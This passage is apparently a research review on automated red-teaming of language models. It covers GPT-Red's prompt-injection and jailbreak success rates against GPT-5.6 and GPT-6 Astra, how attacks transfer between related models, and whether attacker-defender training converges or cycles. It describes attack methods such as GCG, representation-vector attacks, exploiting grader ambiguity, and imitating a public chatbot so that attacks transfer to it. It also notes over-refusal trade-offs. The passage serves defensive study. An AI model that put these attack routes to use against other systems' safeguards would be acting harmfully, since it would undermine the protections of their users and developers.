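The test in the first row is hard because Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each task area, and all of agentic coding, out of training. Robustness rose on all of these held-out sets during training, so GPT-5.6 did more than memorize known attacks. But on the worst of them, up to about half the attacks still succeeded. Some of those failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues warn can keep any model from a perfect score.

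The "under 4%" in the second row is not directly comparable to the 84% that GPT-Red achieved against GPT-5.1. The 84% is a share of scenarios, while the later figure is the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of queries to the defender, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the exact rates for GPT-5.6's three sizes as 3.77% for Sol (the largest), 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Repeated tries would raise these rates, but by less than if the tries were independent, because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. The tests left out the extra safeguards that protect OpenAI's products, so real attackers should succeed less often.

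A more serious problem is that GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker that tested it. GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6 by querying it, but had never been trained against it. A tougher test would continue GPT-Red's training against GPT-5.6 and measure how far its success rate recovered. Wallace and colleagues give some reason to expect a recovery, since further training of their attackers has kept turning up new threats that break existing models.

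The recorded human attacks avoid this problem because GPT-Red did not write them. GPT-5.6 resisted every one, and the single apparent success was a grading mistake. But people had written these attacks against older models and could not revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded.

The defenders improved most against direct injections. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. They also found that GPT-5.6 did substantially better than GPT-5.1 on all six sets of direct attacks they compared. Five sets came from OpenAI's automated attackers and the sixth from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people attack and defend prompts.

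Some of the attacks in these sets exploit the grader more than the defender. In one case the developer had banned symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, whose characters the grading program counted as banned. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguity. For the later tests in the system card, OpenAI improved the grading to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to exploit. Training a defender on ambiguous cases might teach it the grader's quirks instead of the developer's wishes.

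OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as robust to jailbreaks as GPT-5.5 when the attacker could adapt over several turns. GPT-5.6 had become much better at ignoring planted instructions, but this apparently did little to help it refuse harmful requests. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks over several turns, so the result fits the idea that a defender learns mostly from the attacks it faces.

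None of these results isolates GPT-Red's contribution. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many ways besides their training against automated attackers, and Wallace and colleagues report no results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The improvement on attacks like those in training is so large that it is hard to attribute to general progress alone, but general progress could explain much of the improvement on the human attacks.

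Wallace and colleagues also give no figures for over-refusal, though they state that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that their tests suggest the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. This is plausible because the defender was rewarded for finishing its task. Still, we know about the trade-off between robustness and over-refusal in several smaller projects only because they published both numbers.

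### The next model in the line

OpenAI scaled up the approach for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct injections.

We can learn little more from the test at these levels. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, a weaker model than Astra, so some of the improvement may reflect the kind of ability gap that Panfilov and colleagues measured. The failure rate on GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On a separate set of Gray Swan attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell by a factor of about three, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

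Astra also improved on jailbreaks, where GPT-5.6 had not. OpenAI took half of the fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It also used adaptive attackers quite different from those in training, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. These tests are better evidence of general robustness than a test with the training attacker. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits Astra's robustness to new training techniques without describing them, so it isn't clear how much came from GPT-Red's method. The fixed prompts also favour Astra in comparisons with older models, because the attackers had designed them to break those models.

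### Does the family connection matter?

GPT-Red and all the defenders that Wallace and colleagues identify are OpenAI models, but that doesn't show that being related helped. The paper describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's best model at the time, which would be reason enough to start from it. A developer can also update its own models' weights and see their output probabilities, which would be useful even if related models were no better at finding each other's weaknesses.

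The comparisons with GPT-5.5 show that training helped, but they can't show whether a model is its own best adversary, because both attackers come from the same model. The comparison with humans can't either, because too many things differ at once, including the number of tries and the information available.

Two results suggest that shared lineage is a limited guide to which attacks will work. In the nine-defender experiment, an attack on one model often failed on others. If those were all OpenAI models, as the rest of the paper implies, a shared lineage did not give them all the same weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against GPT versions it had not trained with. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models, even though those are further from GPT-5.5 in lineage. The older models' weaker defences evidently mattered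 more than their distance from the attacker.

A direct test would compare GPT-Red with a second attacker that started from another company's model, was about as capable as GPT-5.5, and received the same training against the same defenders. If GPT-Red still found more failures, or if training against it produced a safer successor, its relatedness to the defenders would be a likely reason. OpenAI has not published such an experiment.

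## Do related models find each other's weaknesses more easily?

GPT-Red's results leave open whether an attacker gains anything from being related to its target. A relative could have an advantage in three ways:

- Internal access: the attacker, or a search program working for it, can use the target's weights. GCG does this to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful reply likelier.
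- Self-prediction: the attacker can guess how the target will respond by working out how it would respond itself.
- Shared representations: inside a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called its representation, which later layers use to decide what to write. If two models represent text in similar ways, a prompt that gets past one model's safety training may also get past the other's.

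An attacker doesn't have to be related to its target to get internal access, because anyone who holds the target's weights can grant it. OpenAI could give an attacker built on another company's model the same output probabilities that GPT-Red received. Researchers similarly let an unrelated attacker consult its victim's network in the game of Go. Any advantage from being related must therefore come from self-prediction or shared representations.

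### Why the same weights don't reveal their own failures

An attacker that runs on the target's weights still has to search for the prompts that make the target fail. The weights determine how the model responds to every prompt, but the model can't read them, and they contain no list of the prompts that cause failures. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, and each run of the model shows the result for only one. An unrelated attacker that can query the target can carry out the same search.

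A model might still narrow the search by guessing how it would respond. But it makes that guess under the attacker's instructions, while the target reads the finished prompt under different ones. The guess is also least reliable where it would be most useful, on requests the model has never learned are dangerous. The model will answer these requests as the defender but may never try them as the attacker.

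Co-training makes it less important for the attacker to guess how the defender will reply, because the attacker learns from the defender's actual replies. Good self-prediction could prevent some failed attempts, but an attacker can learn without it. Sharing weights can also hinder the attacker, as when safety training makes it refuse to write attacks.

### Similar models tend to share weaknesses

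The evidence on shared representations is much better. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They disguised 313 harmful requests with 33 known jailbreak strategies, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A prompt's strength against a model is the average of its ten scores, and the prompt counts as a success if the highest score is at least 0.5.

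To measure how similar two models are, the team used 10,000 harmless prompts, so that the models' refusal habits would not affect the result. They recorded each model's representation of every prompt about four-fifths of the way through the network. For each prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations, its neighbours. The similarity of two models is

(neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in at least one model)

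If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The team rarely saw values above 0.5, which would require agreement on about 67 neighbours in 100.

They then measured how well a prompt's strength against one model, the source, predicts its success against another, the target. The transfer score is the probability that a prompt that succeeded against the target was stronger against the source than one that failed against the target. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that strength against the source perfectly separates successes from failures. For each pair of models, the team averaged the scores in both directions.

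Across the 380 pairs, highly similar models never had a low transfer score, but some dissimilar models also had high scores. High similarity therefore seems to be enough for two models to share weaknesses, but it isn't required. Some attacks probably exploit something that most models have in common, such as a tendency to continue a story.

The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The order of the two models in a pair doesn't affect the measures, so the six large models give only 15 distinct pairs, and all 20 give 190 rather than 380.

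The transfer score also reflects which attacks work, not how many. It would be perfect even if only 1% of the prompts succeeded against a target, as long as they were the strongest 1% against the source. A developer could learn from a similar model which attacks to worry about first, but not how often they would succeed.

### Similarity without kinship

Models in one family often have similar representations because they share training data or because the developer trained the smaller models on the output of the larger ones. But unrelated models can be similar too. Angell and colleagues cite the hypothesis that models trained in different ways converge on similar representations as they improve. If that is right, the strongest models from different companies may share many weaknesses, and a related model would have less of an advantage over a capable unrelated one at finding them.

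They also made unrelated models more alike. In three experiments, they trained a student model to imitate how a teacher model from another family replied to 52,000 harmless requests. To preserve the student's safety training, they included its own refusals of harmful requests, but none of the teacher's replies to such requests. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two experiments, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

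After the student was trained on the teacher's replies, attacks that were strong against the student worked better against the teacher. This held for both the fixed set of jailbreaks and new attacks that the team built using the student's weights. Because the experiment changed similarity directly, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of 20 models. Training the student on a third model's replies would be a further check. If attacks then worked just as well against the original teacher, the improvement would come from fine-tuning in general rather than from imitating that teacher.

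If the finding holds, outsiders could also build models with this advantage, not just the developer. An outsider could collect harmless replies from a public chatbot, train an open model to imitate them, and look for attacks on the imitation. That model would resemble the chatbot without sharing its lineage.

### Attacks that carry over to fine-tuned descendants

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested the effect of lineage more directly. They used GCG to build jailbreaks on several public models, then tried each set on five fine-tuned versions of every model. The fine-tuned versions were consistently more vulnerable to attacks built on their own original model than to attacks built on unrelated models. Shared lineage is a likelier explanation than differences in attack strength, because a stronger set of attacks would have worked best against the fine-tuned versions of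 every model.

The team also found that a simple classifier could predict which attacks would carry over, using only the original model's representations of the attacks. This suggests that the weaknesses existed before fine-tuning and largely remained after it.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why kinship matters much more for some attacks than for others. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input, such as its text, from attacks that change its representations directly. In their simplest example, a network computes

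f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the representation of input x, and w turns that representation into an output. A second network can hold the same information in rotated form, with representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input. Any text that fools one will fool the other.

Now add a vector δ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and the attacker chose δ to do the most harm to the first network, the effect on the second is as likely to help as to harm. Its average size, as a share of the effect on the first network, is about

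√( 2 / (πH) )

where H is the number of entries in the representation. With 4,000 entries, that is 1.3%. An attack on representations therefore needs the two models to organise their internal numbers in nearly the same way.

Experiments with language models fit this prediction. The team optimised sets of 80 vectors that made the attacked model answer a harmful request when placed in front of the request. These mostly failed against independently developed models. The team then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved checkpoints, giving 13 versions including the original. Attacks on one version consistently worked on others, often just as well as on the version attacked. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for every pair of versions and below 0.05 for pairs of independently developed models.

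This is the clearest case of an advantage that only related models have, but it has limited use outside the laboratory because people using a public chatbot can send it text but can't insert vectors into its network. The fine-tuning was also light, at no more than 800 steps on ordinary instruction and safety data. A defender trained against thousands of attacks may differ more from its starting model, especially in how it represents attacks.

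Gupta and colleagues also tested text attacks on 16 models that accept both images and text. They built each attack using two of the models and tried it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models used language models from the same family. A shared family therefore seems to help text attacks transfer, but doesn't seem to be necessary.

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed evidence on whether attackers do better against models related to the one they were trained against. An attacker trained against Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 64.2% of HarmBench requests against the 72B model of the same family, compared with 45.3% against Llama-3.1-8B and 43.2% against gpt-oss-20b. But an attacker trained against Llama-3.1-8B succeeded more often against Qwen2.5-7B (89.3%) than against Llama-3.1-8B itself (80.1%), probably because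 the Qwen model was easier to break.

### Using an attack and finding one

These studies mostly show what happens to an attack after someone has found it, rather than how well a model can find attacks, which is the skill an attacker needs in co-training. In *One Leak Away*, a search algorithm found the attacks using calculations from the original model. No model had to understand its own weaknesses or write a persuasive prompt. The results therefore support testing a new model with attacks that worked on its predecessor, but they don't show that the predecessor would be good at inventing new ones.

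The capability-gap study by Panfilov and colleagues does test this skill. Their attackers wrote prompts in ordinary language and, in most of the methods, revised their approach after seeing the target's replies. The team fine-tuned 22 open models to remove their refusals, then used them to attack the original versions of these models and several closed ones. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

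An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. For each target, the team then fitted the equation

logit(success rate) = k · [ logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score) ] + b

where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ). The number k sets how fast success changes with the capability gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The typical values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The table shows what these values predict for a target that scores 40% on MMLU-Pro, when the attacker has about 25 tries at each request.

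| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 64% | 71% |

A copy of the target would be in the middle row. To be as useful as the stronger attacker in the bottom row, it would need to gain about 40 percentage points from being related to the target.

The target's safety training matters at least as much. The fitted values of b imply that an equally capable attacker would succeed 94% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 39% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. The two targets have fairly similar MMLU-Pro scores, so most of the gap comes from something other than capability. If Qwen successfully attacks a copy of itself, that is weak evidence that it is especially good at finding its own weaknesses, because almost any competent attacker would have succeeded.

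The grid of results includes models attacking their own original versions and other members of their families. Panfilov and colleagues don't analyse those pairs separately, so the study neither confirms nor rules out an advantage for related models. For the average target, the capability gap explains about 64% of the variation in success on the logit scale. Being related could account for part of the rest, but so could chance, since each success rate is based on only 50 requests and could easily be off by several points. Anyone with the full grid could check whether attackers tend to do better against related models than the fitted curve predicts.

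Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their MMLU-Pro scores in subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion and psychological insight, which would work on unrelated models as well as related ones.

The team also varied the model that grades the target's replies during an attack. With the same attacker and a more capable grader, the grader's top-ranked attack was more likely to work, but the chance that at least one of the 25 attacks would work hardly changed. Self-prediction might help in a similar way, by letting an attacker pick its best draft before sending anything. Its benefit would then be largest when the attacker has a single try and would shrink as the number of tries grows.

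### Two recent tests that come close

In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* compared several attackers against one defender, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The attackers included Argon itself and models from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. All the attackers started with the same fixed set of strategies, and none had access to the defender's private reasoning.

Argon was better than the weaker attackers at making the planted instruction look like a necessary part of the user's task, and at wording it so that the defender would not become suspicious. The paper links success to general cybersecurity skill, measured with a separate benchmark. That is a reasonable explanation, but self-prediction would also help Argon avoid wording that makes it suspicious. Argon was both more capable than those attackers and identical to the target, so the comparison can't separate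 the two explanations. Running the same attackers against a DeepSeek or Kimi defender would help. If Argon's lead came from capability alone, it should be about as large there, after allowing for how robust each defender is.

*AgentRedBench* (2026) varied only the attacker's family, but it measured how well a guard model detected attacks. The guard, which scans incoming data for planted instructions, was trained on attacks written by two Anthropic models. It caught 99.2% of attacks by those two models and 85–90% of attacks by GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-flash. Its training therefore mostly carried over to other families, but the share of their attacks it missed was at least ten times as large. This doesn't show that related models find more weaknesses, but it does suggest that a defence trained on one family's attacks may have gaps that only attackers from other families reveal.

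### An experiment that would isolate kinship

A proper test would vary lineage and capability separately. The simplest version takes an attacker and a target from each of two model families, A and B, and tries all four combinations. The success rates below are invented.

| | Target from family A | Target from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker from family A | 60% | 70% |
| Attacker from family B | 40% | 60% |

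Against target A, the related attacker beats the unrelated one by 20 points, which looks like a large advantage from kinship. But against target B, the related attacker does 10 points worse than the unrelated one. The attacker from family A is simply stronger. Averaging the two comparisons removes the difference in the attackers' strength:

kinship effect = ½ · [ (s_AA − s_BA) + (s_BB − s_AB) ]

Here s_BA is the success rate of the attacker from family B against the target from family A, and the other terms are defined the same way. In this example, the effect is ½ · (20 − 10), or 5 points. Each comparison keeps the target fixed, so a target that is easy for every attacker to break doesn't distort the result.

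The researchers would then repeat the test with weaker and stronger attackers from each family to measure how much extra capability an unrelated attacker needs to match a related one. They would have to remove the attackers' refusals in the same way and give every attacker the same number of queries, information about the target and amount of training. They would also need several families and repeated training runs, because a 5-point effect in one pair of families could easily be chance.

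Small additions could separate the possible reasons for an advantage:

- To measure the value of internal access, give both attackers the target's output probabilities in one set of runs and withhold them in another.
- To look for self-prediction, compare success on the first try with success after 25 tries.
- To separate similarity from lineage, add an unrelated attacker that has learned to imitate the target's harmless replies. If it does as well as a true relative, similarity is probably what matters.
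- To see whether relatives and strangers find different weaknesses, count the kinds of failure that each attacker finds as well as the total.

This would be fairly cheap without training the attackers. Panfilov and colleagues ran their attacks on one machine with eight A100 processors and spent about $2,000 on queries to closed models. Training every attacker several times would cost much more, but co-training depends on how attackers improve, and a related model's early advantage might disappear once unrelated models are trained too.

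## When attacker-defender training converges and when it cycles

If joint training keeps returning to where it began, each model keeps beating its latest opponent, but the final defender may be no safer than an earlier version. In that case, the head start of an attacker related to the defender matters less.

### A game that spirals

Suppose a system has two weak points, A and B. The attacker picks one to attack and the defender picks one to guard, without seeing the attacker's choice. The attacker scores +1 for attacking the unguarded point and −1 for attacking the guarded one, and the defender scores the opposite. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player picks A half the time.

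Let x be the attacker's probability of attacking A, minus one half. Let y be the defender's probability of guarding A, minus one half. The equilibrium is then x = 0 and y = 0. The two players pick the same point with probability

(½ + x)(½ + y) + (½ − x)(½ − y) = ½ + 2xy

so the attacker's average score is −4xy and the defender's is 4xy.

Gradient training moves each player's probability in the direction that raises its own score. The attacker's gradient is −4y and the defender's is 4x. If both take a step of size 0.05 at the same time, the new values are

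x′ = x − 0.2y
y′ = y + 0.2x

When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = 1.04 · (x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.04, or about 1.02. If the attacker starts by attacking A 60% of the time and the defender guards both points equally, the distance starts at 0.1. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 32 steps, nearly doubling the distance each time. After about 80 steps it reaches 0.5, where the probabilities start to hit 0 and 1. Smaller steps slow the spiral but never reverse it, because a step of size η multiplies the distance by √(1 + 16η²), which is always more than 1.

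Now add a pull of strength 1 towards one half, which subtracts x from the attacker's gradient and y from the defender's:

x′ = 0.95x − 0.2y
y′ = 0.95y + 0.2x

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 0.95² + 0.2² = 0.9425, and therefore the distance by about 0.97, so the players spiral inwards.

This pull is towards the equilibrium, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Suppose it instead drew the attacker towards attacking A 90% of the time, while still drawing the defender towards guarding A half the time. Play would settle just as quickly, but away from the equilibrium, with the attacker attacking A 52% of the time and the defender guarding it 59% of the time. An outsider who always attacked B would then succeed 59% of the time, compared with 50% at the equilibrium.

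A pull of strength 0.1 would cut the outsider's success to 51%, but it would be too weak to stop the outward spiral unless the steps were about four times smaller.

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) studies the same problem in games like poker, which have several moves and hidden information. It proves that under a common family of learning rules, play can keep returning close to its starting point. Changing the rewards can make play converge to a slightly different equilibrium, and in some games one can then recover the original. In the example above, one could do this by moving the target of the pull to wherever play settled and training again. Each repeat would cut the remaining error to about a quarter of its size.

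### Ratings and cycles

Some games never cycle in this way. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating and the difference between two ratings gives the result of their match. In a purely cyclic game, every agent's wins and losses balance out over all possible opponents. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any zero-sum game in which both players have the same options is a sum of the two:

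score of v against w = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

f is the rating and c is the cyclic part. If c is zero and each version beat the one before it, an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones, so self-play makes steady progress. If c is large, an agent can beat the latest version but lose to an older one.

Attackers and defenders have different options, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) handles such games by having the players meet twice and swap roles. Each player is then a team of one attacker and one defender. Each attacker faces the other team's defender, and a team's score is its attacker's success rate minus the other attacker's.

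With two weak points, there are four basic teams:

1. Attack A, guard A
2. Attack B, guard A
3. Attack B, guard B
4. Attack A, guard B

Team 2 beats team 1, team 3 beats team 2, team 4 beats team 3, and team 1 beats team 4. All four have the same rating, so this game is purely cyclic.

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that the games people enjoy combine differences in skill with cycles, in a structure shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the amount of cycling among players of similar skill. The shape is narrow at both ends because the best strategies beat nearly everything and the worst lose to nearly everything. It is wide in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in cycles.

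"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also proves that some games contain enormous cycles. Suppose each player can send the other n bits through its moves while either could still win. A strategy can then use its opening moves to send an identifying number, read its opponent's number, and look up which of them is supposed to win. Any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies is therefore possible, including a cycle through all of them. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, though nobody would use these strategies in serious play.

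This proof does not apply to a single attack and reply, because the defender's only message ends the game. In a longer conversation, both sides can send information before the outcome is settled, so these cycles could occur.

Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents for each of several games and found the shape in every real-world game. They then simulated learning with a population that repeatedly replaced its oldest member with an agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Once the population was large enough, it reached the best strategy in almost every real-world game, but no size was enough in a purely cyclic game. *JiangJun* (2023) later found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most cycling among players of intermediate strength.

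If red teaming had this shape, cycles would mostly affect the middle of training, and training against a large enough population of opponents would get past them. But red teaming may not have it, since people play chess and Go partly because those games reward skill, and nobody designed red teaming to do so. Czarnecki and colleagues found a different shape in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several areas, and stronger players have to mix more and more strategies. A defender with limited capacity and many kinds of attack to guard against may be closer to Blotto than to chess.

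### Ways to break a cycle

One remedy for cycling is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves instead of the latest one. If the defender has guarded A 60% of the time so far, the attacker targets B until the record evens out.

In the two-point game, both averages approach one half, but the latest choices keep alternating in longer and longer runs. The last defender can therefore be easy to beat even when the average is safe. To benefit from the average, a developer would have to keep the old defenders and choose among them at random, or train one model to do as well as the mixture.

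*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a more general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It replaces the plain average with a calculated mixture:

1. Start with one attacker and one defender.
2. Test every attacker against every defender and put the success rates in a table.
3. Calculate a Nash equilibrium of the table, which gives each model a probability.
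4. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn with those probabilities, and a new defender against attackers drawn the same way.
5. Add the new models and return to step 2. Stop when neither does better than the existing mixture.

In the earlier game with two styles of attack, an attack succeeds 10% of the time against the matching defence and 50% of the time otherwise. The first attacker uses A and the first defender guards A, so the next attacker learns to use B. In the new table, B is the attacker's better choice, so the next defender learns to guard B. Plain self-play would now go back to A, but PSRO still has both defenders, and its equilibrium mixes them evenly. No new attacker can succeed more than 30% of the time against that mixture, so training stops.

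Balduzzi and colleagues compared several methods on Blotto and a related game. PSRO did about as well as a simpler method that trains against all past agents equally, and both did much better than the final agent from self-play. When the team counted every agent self-play had produced, self-play slightly beat both methods in Blotto and still came last in the related game, but by a smaller margin. Much of the benefit seems to come from keeping the old agents, regardless of how they are weighted.

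The KL penalty is a third remedy, but it pulls the defender towards a reference model that usually still gives harmful answers to many attacks. It can stabilize training while leaving the defender easier to attack, like the misplaced pull in the two-point game.

Averaging the weights helped AdvGame a great deal, but the average mostly reflects recent training. If each update keeps 95% of the old average, it mostly covers about the last 20 steps. Averaging can smooth out sudden swings, but it won't preserve a defence against an attack that the attacker stopped using hundreds of steps ago. The improvement also doesn't prove that AdvGame was cycling without averaging, since averaging would help with ordinary instability too.

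### A defender that reads the prompt first

In the two-point game, the defender must choose which point to guard before it sees the attack. A language model reads the prompt before it responds, so it can guard whichever point is attacked. With unlimited capacity, it could learn a safe and useful reply to every possible prompt. No attack would then make it change its replies, so training need not cycle.

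Paulus and colleagues rely on this to argue that AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium:

1. Take any one prompt. How good a reply is doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. With the KL penalty, exactly one way of distributing probability over the possible replies is best.
2. The same is true of every other prompt, so there is one best defender, whatever the attacker does.
3. Against that defender, the KL penalty also gives the attacker exactly one best strategy.

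Training can cycle even when a game has only one equilibrium. In the two-point game, for example, gradient steps spiral away from its single equilibrium. The argument's more useful claim is that the best defender stays the same when the attacker changes. If that holds, the defender has a fixed target, and once the defender reaches it, the attacker has a fixed target too.

However, this holds only if the defender can adjust its reply to each prompt independently and is given both the original request behind the prompt and whether that request was harmful. In an appendix, Paulus and colleagues point out that the real defender receives only the rewritten prompt and has to infer the rest.

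That difference can bring the cycle back. Suppose the attacker can turn some harmful requests and some benign ones into the same question. For example, a nurse or a poisoner might ask which medicines are dangerous to take together. If the defender answers the question, the attacker uses it for harmful requests. Once the defender learns to deflect it, the attacker switches to using it for benign requests, where deflecting counts as a mistake, and the defender learns to answer it again.

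If both mistakes are equally bad, the defender should answer a prompt when fewer than half of the requests that use it are harmful, and deflect when more than half are. The attacker controls that share, so this is the two-point game again within a single prompt. Extra capacity doesn't help because the defender can't tell from the prompt who is asking.

AdvGame's judge limits the problem by rejecting rewrites that change the original request's meaning, so ambiguous prompts may be rare. A reply that gives only safe information could also be acceptable in both cases, but the cycle would stop only if the judge rewarded that reply in both.

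### How real networks can still cycle

Even when the prompt makes the intent clear, a real defender may not be able to learn a good reply to every prompt. If it has capacity for only one of two defences, the two-point game applies again. There is little evidence so far that models have reached this limit. AdvGame's 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender became safer on all seven attack tests at once, though it refused a few more harmless requests.

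Forgetting seems more likely. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that blocks a new attack can weaken the defence against an old one. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* reported that the attacker's and defender's rewards swung back and forth until its system began to replay old failures, which may be a sign of forgetting. But rewards can also swing when the attacker keeps finding new attacks and the defender keeps catching up, so the swings don't prove that old attacks were working again.

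The defender also learns only from the prompts it receives. In a run with 50,000 attacks, a style the attacker uses once in 10,000 comes up about five times. This gives the defender almost no training signal to learn or keep a defence against that style, even if the defender has plenty of capacity. If the attacker later rediscovers the style, it will work again.

Replaying old attacks helps keep the defender from forgetting how to handle them and fills gaps in what the attacker currently sends. It helps less with ambiguous prompts, where the defender needs a better response, not just more training.

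### Language models trained against populations

In an early application of PSRO to red teaming, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) built up populations of attackers and defenders from a 3-billion-parameter model. Each conversation had three rounds. The first attack came from an existing dataset, and the attacker wrote the other two. A separate model scored each exchange for toxicity, and scores above zero counted as harmful. Attackers also earned a bonus for variety.

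One way to measure progress in attacker-defender training is exploitability, the total amount the two sides could gain if each switched to its best response. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In one study, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds of training. But nobody can search every possible language model for the best response, so the figure depends on the attackers and defenders that the search finds. If the search misses a stronger attack, the estimate will be too low.

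A defender trained against one fixed attacker had an average toxicity score of −9.65 against that attacker, which is very safe, but +7.43 against attackers from the population. Its success against its training partner was therefore a very poor guide to its success against others. The comparison doesn't show whether training against a whole population was necessary, because a single attacker that kept learning might also have exposed the weakness.

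Ma and colleagues also say that red teaming has the spinning-top shape, because the variation in payoffs rose and then fell during training. This is weak evidence, because the same pattern could appear without any cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Payoffs could become more varied as some models improve before others, then less varied once the defenders block nearly every attack.

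*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler population. Its defender carries out tasks on web pages while a separate attacker adds text meant to make it leak made-up personal data. Both first learn from a larger model's successful examples, then train by reinforcement learning for 15 rounds. The defender trains against attackers drawn evenly from all earlier checkpoints, but the attacker trains only against the latest defender.

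Training the defender against old attackers is only one half of fictitious play, so proofs for the full method don't carry over. In the two-point game, a defender that faced equal numbers of attacks on A and B would score the same whichever it guarded, so it could settle on always guarding A, which the next attacker would exploit by attacking B. But a defender that reads the prompt can learn to block both attacks, and training against old attackers gives it regular practice.

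Wang and colleagues compared training with past attackers to training with only the latest one. They tested Gemma 3 12B defenders against attackers from four sources: the untrained model, an earlier method called SPAG, and both versions of their own method. On average, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against defenders trained with past attackers and 15% against those trained with only the latest. Against the strongest attacker, the figures were 34% and 41%, compared with 55% for the untrained defender.

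On AgentDojo, a test with different tasks and attacks, attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time before training, 5.4% after training with past attackers and 6.6% after training without them. Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a population of attackers is critical to generalisation. But SPAG, which pairs only the latest attacker and defender, also got 5.4%, so a population can't be the only way to get that result.

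The attacker trained with the full method succeeded 55% of the time against the untrained defender, while the one trained without a population of past attackers succeeded 11% of the time. After learning from examples but before reinforcement learning, the attacker had succeeded 16% of the time. If both versions started from that attacker, the one without the population got worse at attacking the untrained defender.

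The attacker may have lost old attacks while adapting to new defences, as it would in a cycle. But it succeeded only 10% of the time against the defender it trained with, so it hadn't become especially good at beating its latest opponent. Its training may simply have stalled. Comparing checkpoints from that run could help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report such a comparison only for the full method.

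### Looking for a cycle in the checkpoints

Suppose training passes through the four teams from the two-point game, and a developer saves a checkpoint of each. The table uses invented attack success rates to show how such a comparison would reveal a cycle.

| | Defender 1 (guards A) | Defender 2 (guards A) | Defender 3 (guards B) | Defender 4 (guards B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 (uses A) | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
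| Attacker 2 (uses B) | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Attacker 3 (uses B) | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
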